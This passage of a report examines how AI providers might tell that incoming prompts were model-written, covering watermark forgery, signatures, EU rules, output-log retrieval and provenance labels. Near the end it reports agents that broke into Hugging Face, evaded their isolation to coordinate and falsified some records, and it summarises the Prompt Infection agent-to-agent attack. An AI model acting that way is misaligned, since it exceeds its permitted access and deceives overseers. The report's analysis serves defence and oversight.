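An attacker can also estimate the key itself. In *Toward Breaking Watermarks in Distortion-free Large Language Models*, Reynolds, Obitayo and colleagues (2025) attacked a scheme whose key is a fixed list of secret numbers. Each symbol in the output reveals whether one of those numbers is above or below the model's probability at that step. Because the scheme reuses the list, an attacker can estimate each number more precisely by collecting more outputs.

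The experiment used 100 prompts on OPT-125M, a very small model, with its vocabulary reduced to two symbols. Forgeries made with the estimated key passed a watermark detector set to a 5% false-positive rate once they reached about 20 symbols, as did text made with the real key. When 5% of the samples were corrupted, the forgeries needed more than 45 symbols.

Many prompts are longer than twenty symbols, but this is an early result in a very simplified setting. The attack uses the model's probabilities, which chatbot users normally can't see. In Aaronson's rule, SynthID-Text and textGrain, the numbers also change with the preceding words, so an attacker can't narrow them down by looking at the same position in many texts.

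Attackers can also train a model to imitate the marked one. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) report in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* that this can forge Aaronson's rule as well as the green list. For their green-list tests, they trained the imitator on 640,000 marked passages of 256 tokens, about 160 million tokens in total. The imitator still couldn't reliably forge a green list with a three-token context.

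Longer contexts also protected TextSeal, a distortion-free scheme. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), attacks that learned its pattern from collected text forged most passages when the context was two tokens, but at most 3% when it was three tokens.

All these experiments used watermarks that researchers had set up on open models. Zhang and colleagues attacked a copy of SynthID-Text from a public toolkit, and Milis and colleagues built their own. Neither group attacked the version in Gemini. Milis and colleagues left out textGrain because OpenAI had released it only days earlier. None of the studies attacked the watermark in Claude, which Milis and colleagues count among the distortion-free schemes. The best available guide to its security is therefore how similar schemes performed, which varied a lot with context length.

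### Traces that forgers leave

A forger who learned the green list from examples knows it best for common word sequences and has to guess for rare ones, whereas the real key works equally well for both. Green words in a forgery therefore tend to appear where the sequence is common.

Gloaguen and colleagues used this difference to build a test that measures how closely each token's colour follows the frequency of its word sequence in ordinary text. Genuine marked text can show some of this pattern too, because common sequences are often predictable, so the watermark has little effect on which token comes next. The test therefore has the provider's model continue the same opening and compares the two texts.

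The table shows the share of forgeries the test caught at a threshold meant to flag 1% of genuine watermarked texts as forged. The researchers joined shorter passages to reach the text lengths in the table. They used a stronger watermark for the three-token context, so that row isn't directly comparable with the others.

| How the forger learned the green list | Context | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
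|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing word frequencies | One token | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Comparing word frequencies | Two tokens | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| Comparing word frequencies | Three tokens | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Training an imitator | One token | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Training an imitator | Two tokens | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

This test would hardly work on a single prompt. It uses the first 25 tokens as the opening for the comparison text, which leaves five tokens of a 30-token prompt to test. Even without that problem, scaling down the best 500-token result gives a detection rate of about 3% at 30 tokens.

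A simpler version doesn't need the comparison text. For the three-token context, it caught 27% of forgeries at 500 tokens and 97% at 3,000. A provider could in principle apply it to a hundred 30-token prompts from the same account, if it had reason to think one forger wrote them all.

The test also detects only forgers who learned the pattern from examples. If someone changes "rewrite" to "delete" in a genuine suggestion, the remaining marked words still came from the provider's model and show no sign of forgery. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that future attackers could learn the pattern more selectively and avoid leaving the traces the test detects.

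### Marks that depend on meaning

Liu and colleagues designed a watermark that should disappear when someone changes what a text means. The model first writes an ordinary reply, then paraphrases it using a green list based on the meaning of the whole reply. The detector recomputes the green list from the text it receives. If the meaning has changed enough, it gets a different list and the old green words no longer count.

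A small model converts the text's meaning into a green list. The researchers trained it to give similar lists for paraphrases and very different ones for texts with reversed sentiment or inserted hate speech. On news articles with Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.98 for unaltered text and 0.72 after paraphrasing, about the same as for the ordinary green list. It fell to 0.35 after sentiment reversal and 0.34 after hate speech was added, so these texts usually scored lower than unwatermarked text.

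Basing the list on the whole text was important. In a version that used only the preceding text, the watermark survived much more often when the attacker changed just the second half.

This approach is harder to apply to prompts. Changing "rewrite" to "delete" reverses an instruction without making it more negative or hateful, so the trained model might not treat it as a change in meaning. Liu and colleagues didn't test instructions like this.

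Ordinary copying could also break the watermark. If the assistant's reply explains a bug and ends with a suggested prompt, the green list depends on the meaning of the whole reply. If a programmer copies only the prompt, the detector may compute a different list from its narrower meaning. The provider could avoid this by watermarking each suggested prompt separately, but the prompt would still have to be long enough for the watermark to be detected.

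### Signatures that anyone can check

With most watermarks, anyone who wants to check a text has to ask the provider. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, by Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, gives two reasons why that can be a problem. The text may be private, such as a medical summary, or the provider may have an interest in the answer, such as when a court wants to know whether the provider's model wrote something.

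Publishing the key to an ordinary watermark would let anyone add the mark as well as detect it. *DHMark* (2026) therefore distinguishes public detection, where anyone can run the test, from public verifiability, where anyone can check the evidence but only the authorised issuer can create it.

Fairoze and colleagues watermark text with a digital signature, which the provider creates with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. The model writes a short opening passage, and the software signs it. The model then writes the rest in small blocks, regenerating each block until a hash of the text matches the next part of the signature. Error correction allows for some blocks that are too predictable to match.

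Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can create a valid signature for a new opening without the private key, so a forger has to copy a long enough stretch of genuine marked text.

That guarantee is much stronger than the statistical ones above, but it needs far too much text for a prompt. The signature is 328 bits long, or 360 with error correction, and embedding one took about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens in the experiments. Even at one bit of entropy per token, the 19-token billing prompt would have less than 6% of the entropy needed. The detector also needs one complete signature, so a user who copies a single paragraph from a long reply would probably lose the mark.

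Someone can also put a genuine signed passage inside a harmful document. For this reason, *DHMark* claims only that a text contains evidence authorised by the issuer, not that the issuer's model wrote the whole text. This matters for prompts too, because a user can paste a long signed reply and add one new instruction at the end.

A provider can also keep its detector private and prove that it ran the detector honestly. *DHMark* describes an earlier system, PVMark, that does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a calculation is correct that don't reveal the secrets used in it. A provider could use this on short prompts, but the detector would miss as many of them as before, and a forgery that fooled it would come with a valid proof.

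### Releasing one of two keys

Milis and colleagues looked for a compromise between secret and public detectors. They first measured how much a public detector would help a forger. The table shows how often their attacks made human-written answers pass as watermarked at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The answers averaged 220 tokens, and the attacker either rephrased them or edited 10% of the words.

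| What the detector reveals | Aaronson's rule, rephrasing | Aaronson's rule, word edits | Green list, rephrasing | Green list, word edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Yes or no | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| A score for every token | 20.8% | 56.3% | 78.6% | 1.3% |

A public detector that shows token scores is risky. Showing only a p-value for the whole text is nearly as risky, because an attacker can change one word at a time and see how the p-value moves. A yes-or-no answer gave forgers little help in these tests, but it helped people remove watermarks. For Aaronson's rule, removal by rephrasing succeeded 81% of the time with it, up from 70% without it.

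Someone with a yes-or-no detector could keep rewording a short prompt until the detector flags one version as watermarked by chance, an attack these tests didn't measure. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, this would take about 1,000 attempts on average if the results were independent, however short the prompt was. Limiting the number of queries would slow this down.

Milis and colleagues build on TextSeal's random switching between two keys to reduce the damage from a public detector. The provider publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other key secret, along with a private detector that combines the scores for both keys. A forger who relies on the public detector can raise the public score, but the secret score stays at chance level. The private detector therefore also checks whether the difference between the two scores is suspiciously large. With the threshold at 0.1%, this check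 wrongly flagged 0.17% of 5,992 genuine marked texts as forged.

The researchers then tested forgers who knew about the check and tried to stay just below its limit. These forgers could see the public score for every token and edit up to 20% of the words. Nearly all of their forgeries passed the public detector, and 29% to 45% also passed both private checks, depending on how far the forgers pushed the public score. Forgeries made by rephrasing the text passed both checks only 3% to 6% of the time.

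A rough calculation suggests that 45% is close to the best a forger can do. The private detector runs one check on the sum of the public and secret scores and another on their difference. Suppose the forger raises the public score just enough to pass the first check if the secret score is average. About half the time, the secret score will by chance be above average, making the sum high enough and the difference small enough to pass both checks. If the secret score is below average, the forgery fails both. Aiming for a higher or lower public score only reduces the forger's chances.

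This protection doesn't work against attackers who learn the watermark from a large collection of marked text. They pick up the patterns of both keys, so the two scores rise together and the difference between them looks normal. In the TextSeal tests, the three-token context stopped most of these forgeries.

Splitting the watermark between two keys also makes short prompts harder to detect. Only about half the tokens carry the public key's mark, so by the same estimate as for edited text, a prompt is roughly as detectable to the public as a single-key prompt a quarter as long. The provider can combine both keys, which raises the equivalent length to about half. A 30-token prompt would then be about as detectable as eight single-key tokens for the public and 15 for the provider.

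## What deployed watermarks can tell a service about an incoming prompt

By December 2026, three of the largest AI companies were watermarking text from their chatbots. Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude, and OpenAI uses textGrain in ChatGPT and Codex.

| | Gemini | Claude | ChatGPT and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All text models, according to Aaronson | 19 models, worldwide | Eligible text in the EU, and some models for API customers who opt in |
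| Code | No public guidance found | Less watermarking than prose | Includes Codex, but works less well on tightly constrained text |
| Short text | No public guidance found | May give no reliable signal | Less reliable |
| Who may use the detector | Very few people, according to Aaronson | Eligible organisations, in a private preview | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

### Coverage and its gaps

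Claude has the best-documented coverage. Anthropic lists watermarked models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. It applies the watermark in the model itself, so the watermark should appear in Claude Code, the API, and Claude models sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users can't turn it off. In August, Anthropic was still working on watermarking older models, and many of them are now on the list.

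Text from six of those older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature, top_p or top_k. The last two settings restrict which candidate words the model may choose from. This matters most for automatic relaying, because a script that feeds one model's output to another usually uses the API, where developers can change these settings.

Anthropic says that comments and other arbitrary choices in code can carry the watermark, but exact terms can't. Aaronson is more optimistic. He told a reader that most code should have plenty of entropy, and mentioned variable names, whitespace and the choice between `c=a+b` and `c=b+a`. That is plausible for a long program with hundreds of these choices, but an install command leaves almost no such choices.

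Much less is publicly known about Gemini's watermark. Google's developer page *SynthID* describes the open-source version, and Gemini's settings may differ. The page recommends a default sequence length of five tokens and describes the watermark as weaker in factual answers.

OpenAI announced on 5 October that it would introduce its watermark over the following weeks. A month later, TIMEWELL (2026) still described the rollout as under way, and no later source found confirms that it is complete. API customers anywhere can switch the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code generated* reports that OpenAI also plans to release the watermarking method, textGrain, as open source. Others could then use the method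 with their own keys, but they would still need OpenAI's key to detect OpenAI's watermark.

### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect it as artificial. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

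The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* covers marking model outputs and informing the people who see them. The Commission's summary of its detailed guidance, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, has the same focus. Neither page mentions model-written text that returns as input, or any need for providers to test what their users send.

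Several exclusions also cover text that people and programs often feed back into AI systems. According to the Commission, providers don't have to mark source code, short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters, or output that passes between machines without any person seeing it. A command such as `npm test` therefore probably needs no watermark, and neither does a prompt that one agent writes for another if no person sees it.

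William Fry, writing about a draft of the guidelines, thought the exclusion for source code probably covered comments inside the code but not a separate explanation. If so, a provider could leave comments unmarked, even though they held most of the evidence in the earlier calculation for a 40-line script. The law firm Stephenson Harwood also lists AI-generated translations among the exclusions, though Claude marks them anyway.

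A voluntary Code of Practice gives providers a recognised way to comply, and Anthropic says it has around 190 signatories. The Code exempts text under 200 tokens and makes internal logging of outputs optional, whereas the first draft required logging "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a clear minimum detection rate, which Desmarais identifies as a source of uncertainty for OpenAI.

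The rules also don't require providers to add marks to anything their models generated before 2 August 2026, so a prompt that someone saved in July and still pastes every week can remain unmarked indefinitely.

### From one company's model to another's

Suppose Claude wrote the prompt about the billing module and the programmer pastes it into ChatGPT. OpenAI's detector looks for textGrain with OpenAI's key, so it would find a match only by chance, even if the prompt were 1,000 tokens long. Pasting the prompt into Gemini would give the same result. Gemini and Claude use related methods, but Anthropic explains that its detector can't recognise another company's watermark because the key would be different.

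The table shows what could recognise the watermark in each case, assuming that the prompt is long enough and nobody has edited it.

| Where the prompt came from | Where the programmer pastes it | What could recognise the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | Anthropic's detector |
| Claude | ChatGPT | Anthropic's detector, or a copy that OpenAI runs with Anthropic's key |
| ChatGPT in the EU | Claude | OpenAI's detector, or a copy that Anthropic runs with OpenAI's key |
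| ChatGPT outside the EU | Claude | Nothing, if the watermark is still limited to the EU |
| Another company's app, built on OpenAI's API | Claude | OpenAI's detector, if that company turned the watermark on |
| An open model running without a watermark | Any service | Nothing |

Sharing keys would let each company run the tests on its own computers. But anyone who holds a key can forge the watermark, which is why Google tells developers to keep theirs private. The companies would also have to share their tokenizers, because a detector has to split the text into tokens the same way as the model that wrote it.

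If all companies used the same watermark, they wouldn't need to exchange separate keys. Google says that models can share a watermark and a detector if they use the same tokenizer and the detector's training examples include text from all of them. This is practical for one company's family of models, but competing companies generally use different tokenizers, and a leaked common key would compromise every company's watermark. For images, however, OpenAI has adopted Google DeepMind's SynthID.

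Alternatively, OpenAI could send the prompt to Anthropic's detector and receive only the result. The keys would stay private, but OpenAI would pass its users' messages to a competitor. It also isn't clear that Anthropic would allow this, since it doesn't list screening another chatbot's incoming messages as a use for the preview. It offers the preview to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools, and to selected businesses that need to check their own Claude outputs.

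Querying several detectors also increases false alarms, just as testing many stretches of one prompt does. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked prompts, and their errors are independent, 18% of unmarked prompts will trigger at least one of them. Bringing that rate back to 1% takes another 4.3 bits of evidence, and the billing prompt had less than 9.5 bits.

A service also needs more evidence if a provider changes its key regularly. Testing a prompt against 12 monthly keys takes about 3.6 more bits of evidence than testing it against one. But a reader of Aaronson's blog suggested that changing keys would let a detector estimate when a model wrote a text, and Aaronson called a timestamp an interesting idea. A date could help a service tell a suggestion made in this morning's chat from a passage in an old document.

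People who check text currently have to try each company's detector in turn, according to IPTC, a standards organisation for the news media. The Code asks signatories to fix this by 2 February 2027, either with an industry standard that routes queries to the right detector or with a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that identifies that detector. A routing standard would save time, but a service would still need permission to use each detector.

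Plain text is difficult to label, because copying a sentence normally doesn't copy a label stored in the file. Hidden characters could be copied with the sentence, but Claude Code strips them out. A second watermark with a public key would survive copying, but it would make model-written text in short prompts even harder to detect.

No agreement between these companies would ensure that text from open models carries a watermark. Google's open-source version of SynthID-Text works as a step in the software that generates text. Developers can add it without retraining the model, but anyone running an open model on their own computer can just as easily leave it out.

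### What a positive or negative result means

The companies make limited claims for their detectors. Anthropic says a positive result means that Claude may have generated or processed the content. Claude might have proofread, translated or summarised someone else's work, and a person might have changed the text afterwards. A negative result doesn't rule out Claude, because the passage may be too short or too heavily edited, or may come from a model that had no watermark at the time.

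OpenAI similarly says a watermark helps answer the question "Was this likely generated by an OpenAI model?", as quoted by ETV Bharat. A positive result can mean that an OpenAI system only processed part of the text, and it doesn't show how much a person contributed, according to Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil*. If the detector finds nothing, a person may have written the text, or editing or translation may have weakened the watermark too much for it to be detected.

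Google's open-source detector classifies text as "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain", and developers set the two thresholds that separate these results. The "uncertain" result would be useful for incoming prompts, many of which are too short to support either of the other two.

A negative result on a short prompt is very weak evidence that a watermarked model didn't write it. Suppose a service believes that half of its 30-token prompts came from such a model, and its detector catches between one in eight and one in four of those, the rough guess from the earlier tests. A negative result then lowers the probability that the model wrote the prompt only from 50% to between 43% and 47%.

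A positive result may not mean that a model wrote the instruction, because much of what people paste into a chatbot is material for it to work on. If the programmer pastes in a 600-token design document that Claude wrote and types "Cut this to one page", a detector that tests the whole message will probably find the watermark, even though she wrote the instruction herself. If she pastes only the short suggestion about rounding errors, the detector will probably miss it. A service that tested every message would therefore tend to flag model-written documents and miss many of the short relayed instructions it was looking for.

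A detected watermark can't link a prompt to an earlier conversation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI say their watermarks don't identify a user or a chat. Anthropic could learn that Claude probably helped write a prompt, but not whether Claude suggested the text to the programmer who submitted it or to a colleague who emailed it to her.

### Whether any provider tests incoming prompts

We found no public statement from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or any other provider that it tests incoming prompts for a watermark. Anthropic describes organisations using its detector to check particular texts or files, and OpenAI is limiting access while outside experts help it evaluate "reliability and responsible uses" (quoted in Cybernews).

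A company may still be testing prompts for its own watermark. It already has the key and receives its users' prompts, so it could run the test without users noticing. Anthropic is probably in the best position to do this because its watermark is used worldwide and covers Claude Code, which suggests prompts to users. But those suggestions are often a single line, which is rarely enough text for the test.

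## Matching new input against stored model outputs

A watermark can rarely identify a one-line suggestion, but a provider that logged its outputs could look the line up. An exact copy is easy to find, however short or predictable it is. Edited copies are harder to find, and a match can be very weak evidence that the model wrote the input if people often type the same words themselves.

### Hashes, word sequences and vectors

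A hash function turns a text into a short string that is always the same for the same text. If the provider stores a hash of every suggested prompt, it can check with a single lookup whether a new prompt matches one of them. Changing even one letter changes the hash, so the provider would first standardise spacing and capitalisation.

The provider can also break texts into overlapping word sequences and count how many they share. The 14-word billing prompt contains 11 four-word sequences, the first two of which are "Review the billing module" and "the billing module for".

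In a similarity search, a model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The search compares two vectors x and y by the cosine of the angle between them, x·y/(|x||y|), which is 1 for identical texts. The provider reports a match if the closest stored text scores above a threshold. The provider can save space with the methods in *A Survey on Deep Text Hashing* (2025), which represent a text's meaning as a binary code, often of 16 to 64 bits. At 64 bits each, the codes for two billion outputs would fit in 16 gigabytes, although codes this short are probably better for finding candidates than for confirming a match.

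Suppose the programmer sends the billing prompt back unchanged, with "rewrite" changed to "delete", or in her own words as "Check our invoicing code for mistakes in how amounts are rounded, and fix every function that deals with money." The vector results below are expectations, and the other results are counts.

| Method | Copied prompt | One word changed | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Match | No match | No match |
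| Four-word sequences shared | 11 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Single words shared | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Vector similarity | Match | Probably a match | Possibly a match |

Every method except the hash still scores the altered instruction as a close copy. However, the provider can compare the instruction with the original in the log and see that the user wrote "delete", whereas a watermark detector has no original to compare it with.

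If the provider accepts matches weak enough to catch the paraphrase, it may also match unrelated text. The unrelated question "Why does the billing module round currency twice?" shares four words with the suggestion, as the paraphrase does. On a common overlap score, twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts, the unrelated question gets 0.36 and the paraphrase only 0.24.

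The score also fails if the log stores only whole replies, because a 14-word prompt copied exactly from a 200-word reply scores only 0.13. The provider should store suggested prompts and code blocks as separate entries, or measure what share of the new message appears in the old reply.

### The 2023 retrieval experiment

Krishna, Song and colleagues ran the best-known test of searching stored outputs in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). They used two databases, one based on books and one on Wikipedia, each with 15 million passages of at least 50 tokens generated by a fine-tuned T5-XXL model. They paraphrased 2,000 passages with another model, DIPPER, and searched for the originals.

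At a 1% false-positive rate, the search found 97.3% of the paraphrases from the book collection and 80.4% of those from Wikipedia. With only a million stored passages, it found 98.3% and 90.0%. A larger database contains more passages that resemble a given human text by chance, so the provider has to raise the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at 1%.

The most successful search method was BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores two texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. In a smaller test with 9,000 stored answers of about 300 tokens, BM25 found 94% to 96% of the most heavily reworded answers, while vector search found 75% to 85%. On the two models where the researchers tested a green-list watermark, it survived in only 51% to 56% of the paraphrases. Word matching probably did well because a long paraphrase keeps many names and technical terms.

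BM25 found less than a quarter of the paraphrases when the researchers cut them to 20 tokens and searched two million passages. The share it found rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens. The billing prompt has about 19 tokens, so a provider would probably miss most rewordings of it, although it would always find an exact copy.

The age of these models matters less than it would for a detector that looks for a machine-like style, because the search only compares texts. The false-positive rate is a bigger concern. Krishna and colleagues say that even a 1% rate is probably too high in practice. They have no formula for the rate at a given threshold, so a provider would have to measure it on its own traffic.

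Storing ChatGPT's output in 2023 would have taken an estimated 5 terabytes a month. Searching 15 million passages took one second on a laptop-class processor. At that rate, searching a month of ChatGPT's output would take about 130 seconds without optimization.

### Later tests

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues stored 1,000 news passages written by a small open model and then paraphrased them repeatedly. Searching the stored text for matches still identified nearly all of the passages after one round of paraphrasing, but about 60% or fewer after five. Few people would reword a prompt five times, but a chain of agents might if each one rewrites the instruction before passing it on.

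Sadasivan and colleagues also made human-written text match the log by asking the model to paraphrase it. The log then contained the paraphrase, and the search reported the original as model-written every time. The same mistake could happen by accident if a programmer asks an assistant to polish her prompt but then sends her own draft. A provider that also stores users' messages can avoid this mistake because it can see that the draft came first.

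*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found that retrieval detected machine paraphrases of 1,000-token texts at least as well as a watermark. It did worse when copied model output made up only 10% or 25% of a longer text, because the surrounding human text lowered the overall similarity. Searching for each paragraph of a prompt separately should reduce this problem, but it creates more chances for a false match.

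That study also asked 14 graduate students to remove the watermark from text by paraphrasing it while keeping its meaning. The rewrites stayed very close to the originals by the similarity measure that Krishna and colleagues used for vector search. A vector search might therefore find many careful human rewrites of long passages, but the study only tested whether the watermark survived.

No one appears to have published a test that searches a log for short prompts or commands that users sent back to a model. Only a provider is likely to have enough stored outputs to run such a test at full scale. Krishna and colleagues estimated that generating a billion ChatGPT responses for one would cost about $1 million.

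### Common commands

A match between new input and a logged output is evidence of relaying only if independently typed text would rarely match. An exact search for `npm test` will find it in the log, but this is almost no evidence that the command was copied from a model, because it appears in a huge number of replies and programmers often type it on their own.

The table illustrates this with invented rates, assuming that relayed text always matches. If a fifth of independently typed commands also match, a match is five times as likely for a relayed command as for an independently typed one, which is 2.3 bits of evidence.

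| Where the provider searches | Independent `npm test` that matches | Evidence, in bits | Independent prompt that matches the billing suggestion | Evidence, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every user's conversations | 100% | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 13 |
| The same account in the past hour | 20% | 2.3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 |

Limiting the search to one account and a short period removes most coincidental matches for the billing prompt. It helps less with `npm test`, because a programmer and an assistant working on the same code will often both think of running the tests at the same point. Krishna and colleagues suggest a time limit for a different use, in which a teacher searches only the weeks when students were working on an assignment.

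The user and the model may also have copied the same source, such as the installation page for Jest. Krishna and colleagues recommend searching the model's training data as well, to catch famous passages the model has memorised. For commands, a list of frequent lines from public code and manuals might be enough, and the provider could ignore any match on it. The list would include most of the short commands that a watermark misses.

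### What the surrounding conversation adds

When the provider finds a rare match, it can open the conversation the text came from and see when the model wrote it, for which account, and what the user had asked. Current watermarks provide none of this information.

The context can change what a match means. The log contains the original of the request a model translated from Portuguese, so the provider can see that the idea came from the user. The provider can also distinguish a prompt the assistant volunteered from one the programmer asked for by listing what she wanted reviewed. When she disputed the claim about invoice totals, she was quoting a reply that the provider can find in the log.

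An assistant often repeats a user's words, so a search of outputs alone would report the user's own phrase as model-written. The provider needs to check whether the user or the assistant used the phrase first. Even if the user did, the phrase may have come from another chatbot.

### Gaps in the log

A provider can search only its own records. If a programmer pastes a prompt suggested by Claude into ChatGPT, OpenAI's logs won't contain Claude's original reply, and a model running on her own computer may leave no log. Companies could exchange hashes of suggested prompts rather than the prompts themselves, but this would find only exact copies.

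Deletion creates other gaps. In 2023, according to Krishna and colleagues, OpenAI kept conversations for at least 30 days, even if users had opted out of having their history saved. A prompt reused two months after the model wrote it could be missing from a log kept for only 30 days. Some business customers have agreements that the provider will retain none of their conversations, so those outputs can't be searched.

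Krishna and colleagues argue that detecting model-written text could justify overriding some deletion requests under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They cite the GDPR's exceptions for freedom of expression and legal claims, and suggest that a future legal obligation might provide another. The EU's code of practice has not created that obligation, because it makes logging optional. According to Freshfields, fingerprinting (storing hashes or similar summaries of outputs) is also optional under the code.

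### Retention and privacy

One argument for logging is that providers already keep many conversations to investigate abuse, so searching them needs little extra storage. A log can also settle disputes that a statistical score can't. If a customer claims that an assistant suggested the prompt that deleted the customer's records, the provider can search for that reply. Krishna and colleagues expect that a provider could use its log to defend itself in a lawsuit. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, suggests that parties to a case could request access, and that retrieval may be the most accurate method wherever the law allows it. Accurate records would also protect wrongly accused users, who could point to the conversation.

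Matching raises privacy concerns because people tell chatbots about their health, their finances and their employers' plans, and may not expect the provider to search those conversations every time a new message arrives. The longer the provider keeps them, the more a breach exposes. Giving a court access to the log for a dispute also exposes people who have nothing to do with it. If outsiders could use the detector, someone could submit a guess about a person's private affairs and learn from a match that the log contains similar text. Krishna and colleagues propose limiting access to trusted users, restricting the number of queries and returning only yes or no. These measures reduce what outsiders can learn, but the provider still holds the conversations.

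Storing a text's vector instead of the text itself doesn't keep it private, because attackers can reconstruct much of the text from the vector. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) proposes generating queries that capture parts of a document's meaning and storing their vectors in place of the document's own. This weakens the link to the original wording, so it would probably also make copied prompts harder to recognise. Hashes protect long, unusual text better, but anyone who obtained a list of ordinary hashes could identify short commands by hashing likely commands and looking for matches.

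A provider could limit the search to the user's own recent conversations. This avoids comparing one customer's messages with another's, and a match there provides the most evidence. The search would miss a model-written prompt that a colleague had emailed to the user, and the provider would still have to retain conversations for at least a short time.

### Reconstructing messages in the Hugging Face incident

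Investigators can sometimes trace instructions in great detail when they have both the sender's and the recipient's records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but had found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

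They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and so could follow assignments from one agent to the next. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent.

The investigators checked how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it because many had gaps. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the team estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

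Some agents communicated through channels that the main collection of messages didn't cover. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, though all the cases the investigators found were small tests. The investigators saw no agent succeed in deleting messages, but METR says it can't rule this out. A provider that relies on logs to trace agents therefore needs to keep those logs where the agents can't change them.

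The work took six days on OpenAI's premises and cost about $400,000 in API credits, mostly because the investigators needed other AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents made mistakes. It also required a record of what each agent had read before acting. A chat service has no such record for a person, who may have read the suggestion in another window or heard it from a colleague before typing the next message.

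## Labels and input records kept by the software

A chat service can't record what a person read before typing a message, but software closer to the user can sometimes record part of it. This software can label text when a model writes it, so that the label arrives with the text. It can also record whether someone typed a prompt, pasted it or clicked a button to insert it, or whether another program sent it.

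### Labels on messages between agents

When one agent writes to another, the software that delivers the message already has the sender's identity. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested LLM Tagging, which puts the sending agent's name in front of each message. They wanted to stop an attack that spreads from agent to agent. Someone hides a malicious prompt in an email, PDF or web page, the agent that reads it copies the prompt into its own message, and the next agent copies it again.

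The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Tagging alone lowered the attacks' success rate by only 5%. Another defence, marking, uses a symbol such as ^ to set agents' text apart from the user's. With marking, 76% of attacks still succeeded once the researchers had adapted the attack to it. Marking and tagging together stopped every attack. Tagging let 3% succeed when combined with an instruction never to modify the user's request, and 16% when combined with repeating the user's request around each agent's message.

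With tagging alone, the agents had accurate labels showing who wrote each message, but they usually followed the malicious instructions anyway. Operators who only need to know whether an agent wrote a message could have their own software read the label, without relying on a model to respond to it sensibly.

However, labels made of ordinary text are easy to imitate. The attack prompt that Lee and Tiwari published includes markers that appear to end the email and begin a new message from the user. They wrote their attacks by hand and caution that automatically generated ones can get past defences like theirs. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) argues that defences between agents should operate at a layer that attackers can't reach by manipulating the prompt.

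Digital signatures are one way to do this. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) considers a user who asks an agent to "analyze quarterly sales data", after which the agent writes a narrower prompt to search a particular file for revenue. The software signs each prompt by computing

σ = Sign(H(text ‖ id ‖ parent ‖ policy ‖ metadata), K)

where H is a hash function, K is the agent's private key, and "parent" identifies the prompt that led to this one. The chain of parents leads back to the user's request, and a derived prompt can't gain permissions that its parent lacked.

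*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic signs Claude's thinking blocks, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. When a developer's program sends a block back, Anthropic's API can use the signature to verify that Claude generated it. This works however short or predictable the block is, but the program has to return the signature along with the words, and someone who copies a suggested prompt out of a reply normally copies only the words.

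### Signed labels in plain text

A label must be part of the text to survive ordinary copying. C2PA, an industry standard for recording where media came from, stores this information in a signed record called a manifest. C2PA's *Implementation Guidance* lists text among the formats that can't hold a manifest and suggests storing the manifest separately. However, version 2.4 of the standard defines three ways to put a manifest in text, which PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes.

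The manifest goes in the HTML of a web page or in a comment in source code. Docs.rs' *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1* shows a shell script with the manifest in lines that begin with #. A programmer who copies one command from the script does not copy the manifest.

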